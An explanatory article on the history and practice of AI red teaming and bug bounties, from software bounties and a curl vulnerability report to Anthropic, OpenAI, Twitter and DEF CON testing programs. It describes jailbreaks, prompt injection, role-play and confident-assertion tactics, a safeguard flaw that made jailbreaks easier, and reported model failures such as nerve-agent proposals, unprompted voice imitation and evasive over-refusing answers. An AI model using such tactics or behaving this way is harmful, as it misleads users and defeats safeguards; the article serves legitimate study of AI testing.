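# Public AI Red-Teaming Programs and Commercial Bug Bounties: History, Growth and Results

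## What are AI red teaming and bug bounties?

AI red teaming is testing an AI system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reports of flaws that meet published rules. Software companies have offered bounties since the 1990s. AI developers first tested their models with their own staff, then with experts they hired, and began offering bounties in the 2020s.

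In AI testing, a flaw is any behaviour or condition of a system that breaks a safety, security or use policy, whether or not a programmer made a mistake. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a nerve agent has a flaw even if its code runs exactly as written. Much of the difficulty in extending bug bounties from software to AI comes from this definition.

### Who tests, who pays and who sees the results

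In external red teaming, the developer selects testers who are not its employees, usually under contract. Public red teaming is open to people the developer has not individually chosen. An outside tester is anyone who tests an AI system but is not employed by its developer, whether they take part in external or public red teaming or work independently. A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published set of rules for reporting flaws, whether or not the developer pays for reports. It may include a safe harbor, a promise not to sue, ban or report people who test in good faith and follow the rules.

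| Arrangement | Who chooses the testers | Who pays | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | The developer | The developer | The developer, which decides what to publish |
| Public red teaming | Testers volunteer, within the entry rules | A developer or sponsor may offer prizes; some testers work unpaid | The organisers and developers, sometimes the public |
| Bug bounty | Testers volunteer, unless the program is by invitation | The organisation running the program, for each valid report | That organisation and any company it hires to run the program; the public if the rules allow |
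| Disclosure policy without a bounty | Testers volunteer | Nobody | The organisation first, then anyone the reporter tells |

The rows overlap, since a bounty open to anyone is also public red teaming. A bias bounty, which pays people for showing that an AI system treats groups unfairly, can take either form.

In *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted that rewards can attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but can also bring in more low-quality reports. The 2020 order told federal agencies to publish disclosure policies but left bounties optional. It forbade agencies to limit testing to vetted people or US citizens, and allowed them to ask reporters to delay publication only for a reasonable time.

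### How software companies came to pay outsiders

*Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021) begins its history of bug bounties in 1983, when the software firm Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Few companies copied the idea. According to Newsbytes' *Netscape Offers Rewards To "Bug Catchers"* (1995), Netscape announced a "Bugs Bounty" in October 1995 for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. It offered $1,000 to the first person to report each severe security bug, and merchandise for lesser bugs. Mozilla, which grew out of Netscape, began paying $500 for critical security bugs in 2004. Around the same time, firms such as iDefense were buying information about flaws from the people who found them, reporting the flaws to the software's maker and warning their own customers early.

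Google opened a bounty for its Chromium browser in 2010, and Facebook launched one soon after. Alex Rice, then in charge of product security at Facebook, recalled in Decipher's oral history *Uprising in the Valley* that the company had spent the year before its bounty hiring a different security firm every week to attack its site. Those 52 tests turned up about 80 vulnerabilities. The bounty opened on a Friday, and by Monday morning Facebook had some 300 confirmed vulnerabilities. Nobody matched the two sets for severity, so the comparison is loose, but it explains why security teams took notice. A Microsoft executive had said publicly in 2008 that the company would never pay for such reports, but it started its first bounty in 2013.

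Most organisations could not absorb that volume of reports. Casey Ellis, who founded the Australian company Bugcrowd in 2012, recalled in the same oral history that when he asked customers why they had no bounty, they said they did not trust hackers, could not hold a conversation with the entire internet, and had no idea how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Rice co-founded HackerOne, also in 2012, with three Dutch security testers who had found a vulnerability at each of 100 technology companies and had mostly failed to get anyone to take the report. Both companies are bounty platforms, which run bounty programs for other organisations. *Bounty Everything*, a study of hackers' working lives, found that such platforms now handle the vast majority of bounty work.

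The US federal government's first bug bounty was "Hack the Pentagon", which the Department of Defense hired HackerOne to run in the spring of 2016 on a limited set of public-facing systems. Some 1,400 people registered, and 250 of them sent in at least one report. The department judged 138 of the vulnerabilities valid and new, all of which its earlier tests had missed. The program cost $150,000, about half of it in bounties, or less than $1,100 per vulnerability. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, according to the US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The lasting result may have been the disclosure policy that HackerOne persuaded the department to add at the last minute, for people who found something outside the contest. By 2021 the policy had brought in close to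 25,000 reports, according to one of the officials involved, cited in *'Drive It Like You Stole It'* (Fisher, 2021).

### One software report from start to finish

On 30 September 2023, programmer Jay Satiro reported a flaw in curl, a free tool for moving data across the internet that is built into a huge number of other products. Under certain conditions, curl copied a web address into a block of memory too small to hold it, overwriting the data next to it. An attacker may be able to use this kind of flaw to crash a program or take it over.

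A report like this first goes through triage, the sorting of incoming reports by whether they are valid and how serious they are. If a company pays HackerOne for triage, the platform's analysts first remove duplicates and reports with no substance, and the company's own staff then check the rest. The software company GitLab, in its *HackerOne Process*, tells its staff to "trust but verify" the platform's work, confirm that the report is within scope (the list of systems and kinds of flaw for which a program accepts reports), score its severity and assign it for repair with a due date. The report does not count as "triaged" until these steps are done. HackerOne's *Report States* reserves that status for a vulnerability that is live and reproducible. The checking takes up much of the labour. Akgul, Eghtesad, Elazari and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and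 Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, list invalid and duplicate reports among the main inefficiencies of the bug bounty system.

For the severity score, GitLab and many others use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public formula that turns a few judgements about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 the analyst answers four questions about how easy the attack is: whether it works over a network, whether it needs special conditions, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. Three more concern the damage to confidentiality (can the attacker read data?), integrity (change it?) and availability (shut the system down?), each rated none, low or high. Every answer carries a fixed weight. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10:

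- ease of attack = 8.22 × the product of the four attack weights
- impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A are the weights for the three kinds of damage

The easiest possible network attack contributes 3.9 to the score. Total loss of one of the three properties adds 3.6, for a score of 7.5 ("High"). Total loss of all three adds 5.9 instead, for 9.8 ("Critical"). The security company Checkmarx scores the curl flaw at 7.5 in its entry *Heap-based Buffer Overflow*. The curl project rated it "High" but published no number.

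Satiro earned $4,660, then the largest bounty paid for a curl bug, and the project received another $1,165. The money came from the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that technology companies support to reward work on shared software. Satiro also wrote the fix, which makes curl return an error when an address is too long, and a new test checks that it does. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, explained in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023) that he had introduced the error in 2020, that it had gone unnoticed for 1,315 days, and that the automated code checkers he ran regularly had never detected it.

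Publication was the last step in a process that took eleven days. The project warned the makers of operating systems on 3 October, then released the corrected version on 11 October with its advisory, *SOCKS5 heap buffer overflow* (2023). The advisory lists every affected version under the catalogue number CVE-2023-38545, so curl users can check whether they need to update.

### The same steps for a model failure

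Suppose an outside tester finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and uses it to get instructions the model should refuse to give. (A jailbreak that works across a wide range of forbidden requests is called a universal jailbreak.) The jailbreak works in seven of the tester's twenty attempts.

Triage is already awkward, because the report has to be reproducible. Meta's bounty rules exclude AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced", one of several such exclusions that Piao, Woods and Li (2025) collected in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. Conventional software can also fail intermittently. The curl overflow happened only when another server responded slowly, but Satiro could point to the line of code responsible, which explained the intermittency. A model's failures can't be traced to a line of code in this way. Cattell, Ghosh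 and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that models lack distinct exploited and non-exploited states, so a report about one has to meet a statistical standard instead. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is worth little, and even thousands may require only an update to the training data. A repeatable way around the filter is much more valuable to report. Some other failures are unacceptable to a developer even once. Where a given failure falls between these extremes has to be judged case by case.

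CVSS is little help in rating the severity of a jailbreak. The jailbroken model has leaked no data, altered no records and stayed online, so all three kinds of damage are rated "none" and the score is zero, however easy the attack. An analyst could argue that the jailbreak damages the integrity of the safeguards, but then a rude poem and a recipe for a nerve agent would get the same score. Severity depends on what the answer enables someone to do, including whether the instructions are correct, whether the asker could have found them in a library, and how much skill it takes to use them. Judging this requires a chemist or a biologist more than a security analyst. Jailbreaks now have their own severity scale.

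Bounties normally go to the first person to report a flaw, so programs have to decide which reports are duplicates. HackerOne lets a program close several reports as duplicates when a single fix resolves them all. If two testers submit differently worded jailbreaks, there may be no single fix that shows whether they found the same flaw.

Software bugs and model flaws differ most in how they are repaired. Stenberg's project changed one decision in one function. Cattell and colleagues point out that fixing a model may mean retraining it, changing its design or redefining its purpose. A developer can also add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones, but this does not change the model's own behaviour. OpenAI said it excluded problems with model behaviour from its bounty partly because they are not standalone vulnerabilities it can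 fix directly. Google wrote that "fully mitigating" jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible".

It is also unclear when to close the report. HackerOne treats a flaw as resolved once nobody can reproduce it. If retraining has cut the jailbreak's success rate to 5%, a tester who makes 20 independent attempts still has a 36% chance of seeing no success (0.95 to the power of 20). Reducing the chance of missing the flaw to below 5% takes 59 attempts, and those test only one wording of the jailbreak.

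An advisory like curl's would also be hard to write for an AI model. Most consumer models run on the developer's servers, where users cannot see which version they have and outsiders cannot test an old version after the developer changes it. Competing developers' models can also share a weakness without sharing any code, so no single developer can fix it for all of them. Curl was in other companies' products too, but one project owned the code and could fix it for everyone. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier case in which researchers reported that a single trick with invisible text encoding worked on a range of commercial language systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the providers did not fix the flaw at the time. A company that builds an app on someone else's model may also receive reports about a system it does not control.

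### The case for looking only at the outcome

Many security engineers would say that all this overemphasizes how an attack works. In their argument, which Piao and colleagues trace to the security writers Ross Anderson and Bruce Schneier, whether an attacker can break a security property matters much more than how. SQL injection, a long-standing problem for websites, involves slipping database commands into an ordinary form, while prompt injection uses text planted by a third party to make an AI system act against its user's wishes. If either one exposes customers' records, the company has a vulnerability and ought to pay for the report.

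For leaks and hijacked accounts this seems right, and it removes several of the difficulties above. The tester needs to produce the stolen record only once, because a system that leaks one time in twenty is still insecure. CVSS works as intended, and the developer can often fix the flaw without retraining the model by cutting off its access to the data. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, for example, patched a prompt injection that let attackers run their own commands, although its disclosure policy did not mention AI. Across the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, policies most consistently accepted flaws that they described as ordinary breaches of this kind.

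The argument is much weaker when the answer itself is the harm. Piao and colleagues compare AI companies with the makers of spell-checkers, whom nobody expects to stop their product from correcting an abusive letter. On this view, the public's expectation that AI companies will prevent harm is new, and a jailbreak is a flaw only to the extent that a developer has accepted that duty. HackerOne now offers its customers two safe harbors, one for research on conventional software and one for AI research, which also covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs. Adopting the AI safe harbor does not widen a program's scope, so a tester can have a company's promise not to sue over a jailbreak but no prospect of being paid for it.

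## Who tested AI models before the public was invited?

Microsoft set up a dedicated AI Red Team in 2018, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams*, about four years before the release of ChatGPT. The team tests AI products for harmful answers and ordinary security holes before customers get them. Its head, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, said in a Microsoft article about the team that security, responsible AI and AI safety were "different facets of the same coin". The team attacked more than 100 generative AI products in its first seven years, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's own baddie team 'attacked' more than 100 generative AI products*.

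A company's own staff can test a model before it is ready to show outsiders, and without exposing trade secrets. But they can only judge what they understand, and few software companies employ nuclear engineers or Farsi speakers. In 2020, researchers, including some at OpenAI, proposed that developers pay the public for reports of bias and safety flaws. Developers of large language models turned first instead to outsiders they could recruit and brief themselves.

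### Anthropic's crowdworkers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States to try to make an AI assistant say harmful things, as Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Of these, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The researchers estimated that this came to at least California's minimum wage, then $15 an hour. The other 17 came from the freelancing site Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

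At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one, which doubled the chances of catching a failure. Anthropic used these choices to train a "preference model", a separate AI system that scores how harmless an answer is. After each conversation the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The workers did not know which of twelve models they were attacking. The models were of four types, each in three sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

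| Type of model | What Anthropic did to make it safer | How hard it was to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Almost nothing: one sample conversation to show the format | Easy, with little change as models grew |
| Prompted | Showed it 14 sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | About the same as the plain model |
| Rejection sampling | Generated 16 answers each time and kept the two that the preference model scored least harmful | Hardest overall, with little change as models grew |
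| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trained it further to give answers that the preference model scored highly | Harder as models grew, matching rejection sampling at the largest size |

The improvement in the last row appears only in the preference model's scores. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. Anthropic had trained those models to score well with the same preference model, so their high scores are weak evidence of safety. Rejection sampling did better on both measures, but the researchers thought this was partly because those models tended to be evasive, which makes an assistant less useful.

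People also disagreed about what counted as a success. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the same scale. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

Anthropic published all 38,961 attacks. Nearly half were on the largest prompted model, because the researchers needed that data to train the preference model. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused a template and changed a word or two each time, which made sense because they were paid per task. Nobody tried to misuse the models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found successful kinds of attack that were absent from the published set. The researchers had no reason to think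 that workers who asked for bomb instructions could tell whether the answers would work, so they suggested bringing in organisations that specialise in such subjects.

Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that if they published their data, other people could use it to train a harmful model or pick out the nastiest answers to embarrass the company. They published anyway, partly because few others could afford to collect such data (the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000). They also wrote that most organisations doing this work have "strong counter-incentives to share their findings". The models they tested were far weaker than current ones, so the rankings are now out of date.

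### OpenAI's experts

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL·E 2, an image generator it had not yet released. One of their main suggestions was to open the model only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people had access in the early weeks, according to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the testers also found a way around the safeguards against sexually explicit images, which OpenAI strengthened before release.

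OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. It engaged more than 50, from fields including chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times. Each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. If OpenAI paid 50 people at that rate for those hours, the testing cost between $50,000 and $200,000, roughly what the Pentagon spent on its first bug bounty.

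Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, got GPT-4 to propose a new nerve agent. With outside tools connected to the model, he also got it to find somewhere that could produce the agent. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses of AI, got more detailed help with a cyberattack than she had expected. Both findings depended on the tester being able to recognise a dangerous answer. Kahn and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months of testing. OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before launch.

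Other problems remained after the test. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher, found that the model invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and that even later versions stereotyped marginalised groups. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only tester from Africa. OpenAI acknowledged in the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report it published with the model, that its testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it recruited them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind. It said it had reduced risk in many of the areas the experts identified, but that "many risks still remain".

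In September 2023 OpenAI stopped recruiting testers separately for each release and set up a standing pool, the Red Teaming Network. Anyone could apply until 1 December, even without AI experience. OpenAI chose the members, decided which of them to call on for each project, and paid them for their testing time, which could be as little as five hours a year. Members worked under non-disclosure agreements.

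### How a contracted test works

Ahmad and colleagues divide the procedure into four steps. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, illustrate it well because the company published unusually specific numbers. More than 100 outside testers took part between March and June 2024, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Together they spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries, a much wider range than OpenAI had described for GPT-4's testers.

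OpenAI's staff first decide what to test by asking who might use the model to cause harm, who would suffer and how, then recruit people with the right knowledge. For DALL·E 3, an image generator, misleading pictures and bias were more pressing than the scientific and cybersecurity risks OpenAI had prioritised for GPT-4. For the o1 models, OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists jailbreaks, the planning of real-world attacks, natural science, and AI research and development as areas to test. The testers can then suggest areas the staff missed.

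The second decision is which version of the model the testers get. An early version without safeguards shows the underlying risks more clearly, but the findings may be out of date by release. Such versions can also be awkward to use, and the experts struggled to get useful results from the most basic version of GPT-4. The released product has every safeguard in place, including account monitoring, but by then users are exposed to whatever the testers find. OpenAI spread its testing of GPT-4o over four phases. Ten people tested early versions, 30 tested versions with the first safeguards, and 65 took part in each of the last two phases, the last of which used a near-final version in the iPhone app.

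OpenAI tells testers to explore as they like when it is looking for unfamiliar risks. When it wants to check a known risk, it may specify the kind of attacker to imitate and the form the findings should take. Testers send prompts through a computer program, the ordinary app, or a special page that displays several answers side by side. They usually record the prompt, the answer, the kind of harm, and how serious they think it is and why.

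In the last step, staff compare each finding with OpenAI's policies. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. They can then turn the findings into an automated test. For DALL·E 3, they gave GPT-4 some of the testers' prompts and had it write many more like them. A second program, also using GPT-4, checked whether the language model that passed requests to the image generator had refused or safely rewritten each one. OpenAI can rerun a test like this on every later version without hiring anyone. This turns a single tester's discovery into a failure rate the company can track, which helps because AI flaws are hard to reproduce. However, the test covers only the kinds of failure somebody thought to include.

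Testing led OpenAI to change GPT-4o's voice feature. During testing, the model occasionally began imitating the user's voice unprompted, an ability that could help a fraudster impersonate someone. OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few voices it had recorded with actors, and added a classifier that checks the output and cuts it off if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice, but about one alarm in 20 was false, so some harmless conversations ended early. OpenAI wrote that the underlying weakness remained in the model.

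### What the testers could miss

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is expensive and that its findings become outdated as developers update their products. As models improve, testers need more expertise to judge whether an answer is dangerous. A newly discovered jailbreak can help attackers if it leaks. Testers with research or business interests may also benefit from seeing a model early.

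The work can be distressing too, especially for people from groups that the harmful answers target. When Anthropic surveyed the people who reread its crowdworkers' conversations, they reported little distress, averaging 0.31 for "upset" on a scale from 0 to 4. But the survey covered only 15 people, who could skip any conversation after a preview.

Automation can take over some of the work. OpenAI has trained models to generate attacks on other models, and Microsoft offers PyRIT, a free tool for automating red teaming (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Releases Open Source AI Safety Tools for Agent Development*, 2026). In 2024, OpenAI found that automated attackers produced far more examples than people could, but tended either to repeat known strategies or to try new ones that did not work. Its researchers made progress by also rewarding the attacking model for differing from its past attempts.

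### What the companies kept for themselves

Developers brought in outside testers for their expertise and language skills. Ahmad and colleagues give credibility as another reason, because outside experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest". An outside chemist does have less reason than an employee to play down a dangerous answer, but the developer still chose the chemist, paid the fee, decided which version of the model to provide and when, and controlled what the public learned. OpenAI published many of its testers' findings, including unflattering ones, but outsiders cannot tell what it left out. Ahmad and colleagues say that red teaming needs to be paired with thresholds set by people outside the company, and with ways to hold the company accountable for the risks that testers find.

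Microsoft loosened some of this control with its External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), announced on 27 July 2026. The company said in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that no single internal team could match the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge that testing now requires. The first part of EXTRA gives unrestricted financial gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, so the labs choose their own research and owe Microsoft no particular results. The University of Washington and New York University (NYU) each received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*; NYU, 2026). If every lab received the same amount, the total was $450,000.

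That is a modest sum for a company of Microsoft's size, and a $25,000 gift would not pay a full-time researcher for long. Some recipients had also worked with AI companies. Emily Tseng, who leads the Washington lab, worked on AI safety as a postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research. Sam Bowman, one of the NYU group's three leaders, co-authored Anthropic's crowdworker study. This experience is useful for the work, but it makes the labs somewhat less independent than the word "external" suggests.

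In the second part, which is more like OpenAI's network, Microsoft is recruiting specialists in particular attacks, languages and cultures to join its red team's tests directly. The announcement left out how many specialists Microsoft wanted, what it would pay them and whether they could publish their findings. It described the labs' research topics, including attacks on AI systems and the use of AI to defend computer networks, but included no findings from either part.

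## What did the first public programs find?

By April 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to check whether the organisations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) made ten recommendations for making developers' claims about their AI easier to check. One was that developers try out "bias and safety bounties", modelled on the bounties software companies pay for bug reports. The report's 59 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google.

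They reasoned that people outside a company had little incentive to look for bias or safety problems, and no formal way to report them. They argued that although users often took problems to social media or the press, some would go to the company first if it asked for such reports and paid for them. As partial evidence, they pointed to the many millions of dollars that software bounties had paid out. Journalists and campaign groups had played a large part in exposing biased systems, and some biases took serious work to find. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, had uncovered racial bias in a medical algorithm that affected millions of patients.

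The proposal left most practical questions open, including how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to judge reports and when to publish them. It also raised the concern that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurance that a system was safe. It suggested that a company might sometimes pay for a flaw it could not readily fix, because telling users about the flaw is valuable in itself.

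### Twitter's bias bounty

In 2021, Twitter ran what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty, on the software that cropped pictures in users' feeds. The software used a saliency model, an AI system that predicts which part of a picture people will look at first. In October 2020, users complained that the software treated some groups unfairly. Twitter tested the model and agreed. In May 2021, it published the code and began showing standard photos uncropped on phones.

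Entrants had from 30 July to 6 August 2021 to find harms that Twitter had missed, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter. HackerOne hosted the rules and paid the winners, whom Twitter announced at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference in Las Vegas. One of the four judges, Ariel Herbert-Voss, had co-authored the 2020 proposal. Twitter kept the contest separate from its security bounty and said it would close any bias report sent to the security bounty as "Not Applicable".

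Rumman Chowdhury, who ran Twitter's machine learning ethics team, and Jutta Williams, a product lead on the team, led the project, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). Twitter wrote in *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. The rubric had to be concrete enough to rank entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had listed. It gave different points to different types of harm, with a focus on representational harms, which concern how a system portrays a group. Entrants earned points for explaining why their approach mattered as well as for their code.

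Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student in Switzerland, won first place. He compared the model's output for altered versions of faces and showed that it tended to favour slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned ones. The runner-up found that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third-place entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another prizewinner showed that it favoured emojis with lighter skin. Several entrants independently found similar harms, and some looked at groups that Twitter's own study had not covered, such as veterans and people with disabilities. Some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

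Behr's *Twitter Offers Cash Prizes to Tackle Bias in Image-Cropping* reports that prizes ranged from $500 to $3,500 and totaled $7,000. That is very little for such a range of findings. But AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that Twitter had opened up a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already have tested by posting pictures from a dummy account. Opening the algorithm that ranked posts or the one that matched users to ads would have been much more significant.

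The bounty also didn't lead to the main fix, since Twitter had started to abandon automatic cropping before the contest opened. But Twitter promised to use the rubric in its own risk assessments. It also traced some of the bias to the training data, which were public recordings of where people look in pictures. Other companies that used the same data therefore had reason to check their own models.

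### Who benefits from a bias bounty?

Halladay (2022) reported in *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* that some smaller companies were following Twitter's example by January 2022. That month the Algorithmic Justice League, a research and advocacy group, published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study of whether more companies should adopt the idea. Kenway, François and colleagues interviewed people who ran bounties, including HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer, and examined Twitter's contest as a case study.

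Researchers found that a few companies had already extended bounties beyond security bugs, though no clear best practice had emerged. Google and Facebook paid for reports of data abuse, and Rockstar Games paid for reports of errors in the software that flags cheating players. Paying for more reports achieves little unless a company has the staff and procedures to rank reports of harm and act on them.

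Their sharpest criticism was that bounty platforms favour the organisations whose systems the testers attack, for example when deciding whether a tester may publish a report. A handful of platforms dominate the business, and their income comes from these organisations. The organisation typically has a right to keep the report secret. Secrecy matters more for bias than for most software bugs, because the people a biased system harms are often not its customers and may never learn about the bias unless somebody publishes it.

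The authors also warned against recruiting only computer scientists, since community advocates may understand a harm better than programmers do. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023), a study of how queer communities could help evaluate AI harms, observes that companies often turn to AI audits defensively, after public criticism, and that auditing rarely requires anyone to examine the balance of power between auditors and the communities concerned. Twitter's contest fits the first point, because users had complained nine months earlier.

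### Eight chatbots and 2,244 testers

The next large event at DEF CON, the Generative Red Team Challenge in August 2023, drew a much bigger crowd. The AI Village, the conference's AI group, held it with SeedAI and Humane Intelligence, where Chowdhury had moved by then. Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI supplied language models, and Scale AI built the testing site, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

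Contestants chose from 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, do a sum wrong, invent a landmark, give false information about citizens' rights, or assert that one group of people is worth less than another. The organisers linked each task to the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Contestants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation and received points if the graders agreed. The organisers did not pay for individual flaws, but the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

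*Generative Red Team Challenge* presents the organisers' initial data, which record 2,244 participants over two and a half days, including 220 students whom SeedAI had flown in from 18 states. Participants held 17,469 conversations, with an average of about 73 messages per person, including the models' answers, so most people tried the models only briefly. Graders accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The three winners had 58 of their 72 submissions accepted, or 81%.

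Contestants did best at getting the models to make mistakes. Graders accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. Contestants found it harder to make the models break their own rules, although the models protected sensitive information poorly. People submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so these percentages are not the models' error rates. The models are also several generations old.

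In the organisers' transparency report, Victor Storchan, Ravin Kumar, Chowdhury and colleagues found that the most successful tactics in the conversations looked much like ordinary use, according to the summary reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). Contestants asked for a story or a role play, or spoke confidently about a subject until the model agreed with them. People who mean no harm do these things too, so they may lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. The team also found that models generally matched the harmfulness of what a user wrote without pushing the user further, and in a few cases calmed the conversation down.

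The data were much less useful for comparing developers. The organisers did not label the conversations by company. Some companies had also supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied a complete service with extra layers of protection. The White House had promised in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) that the data would help researchers understand how well the companies' different safeguards worked, but researchers can learn little about that from pooled data without company names.

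Participants also focused on some tasks far more than others, with 2,350 conversations on the credit card task, 275 on misinformation about citizens' rights and 191 on "overcorrection", where an attempt at fairness leads a model to treat a minority group differently. The contest therefore produced the least evidence on some of the social harms that its organisers most wanted the public's help with. The organisers published the conversations for researchers and suggested that developers use them to test whether new models refuse harmful requests.

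### Paying for a well-argued report

The following year's event had a single target, the language model OLMo with its safeguard classifier, WildGuard. OLMo is an unusually open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the event "less flashy and more procedural" than its predecessor. The organisers gave OLMo a model card, a public description of what a model is for and how well it performs, and deliberately filled it with claims too ambitious to be true. They paid testers for written reports showing where the model fell short of those claims.

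*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 of a possible $10,000. The event used Cattell and colleagues' proposed definition of a flaw, which covers any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope. Nobody can show a violation of intent that the developer never stated, so the event tested the model's documentation as well as its behaviour.

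Staff from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, judged the reports on site. They considered whether each problem was important, supported by the evidence, and in conflict with the documentation. The software recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped testers from showing only the model's failures. Testers and judges exchanged messages through Bugcrowd's system.

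Each report made a small scientific argument, so checking it was like reviewing a research paper. To manage the work, the judges did quick checks first and spent more time only on the reports that passed. They sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the tester had shown one example of a known weakness when the judges wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

One security engineer began by submitting single prompts that had produced harmful answers, and was frustrated when the judges rejected them. On the first day, the judges introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 awards for systematic failures. Testers could mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each, so by that evening the judges had stopped paying for single jailbreaks, which frustrated him again. After several conversations with the judges, he put together broader evidence, won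 two $500 awards and received a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the event's total payout.

McGregor and colleagues concluded that the small awards had kept the engineer participating but needed a limit. They recommended a reputation system like the one Bugcrowd runs for commercial clients, so that judges spend less time on people who have not understood the task. But such a system might have excluded the engineer, whose early reports were the kind it was meant to filter out.

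A policy researcher instead challenged the model card's claim that OLMo could handle all common uses, which seemed to include legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice and sometimes made it up, and the judges changed the card to rule out that use. Another Allen Institute document, which the testers had not seen, already ruled it out. McGregor and colleagues write that the change substantially reduces the risk of repeating two real cases in which lawyers filed briefs citing invented judgments. That seems overstated, because the new wording helps only people who read the card, and someone using an app built on OLMo might never see it.

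The judges also discovered by accident that WildGuard wasn't working as intended. It was supposed to trigger a guaranteed refusal when it detected a dangerous request, but at the event it only sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Since most reports concerned ways around the safeguards, many of them reflected how the two systems were connected as well as any weakness in either one. Testers could not see this set-up, and users of commercial products usually can't see how those systems are connected either.

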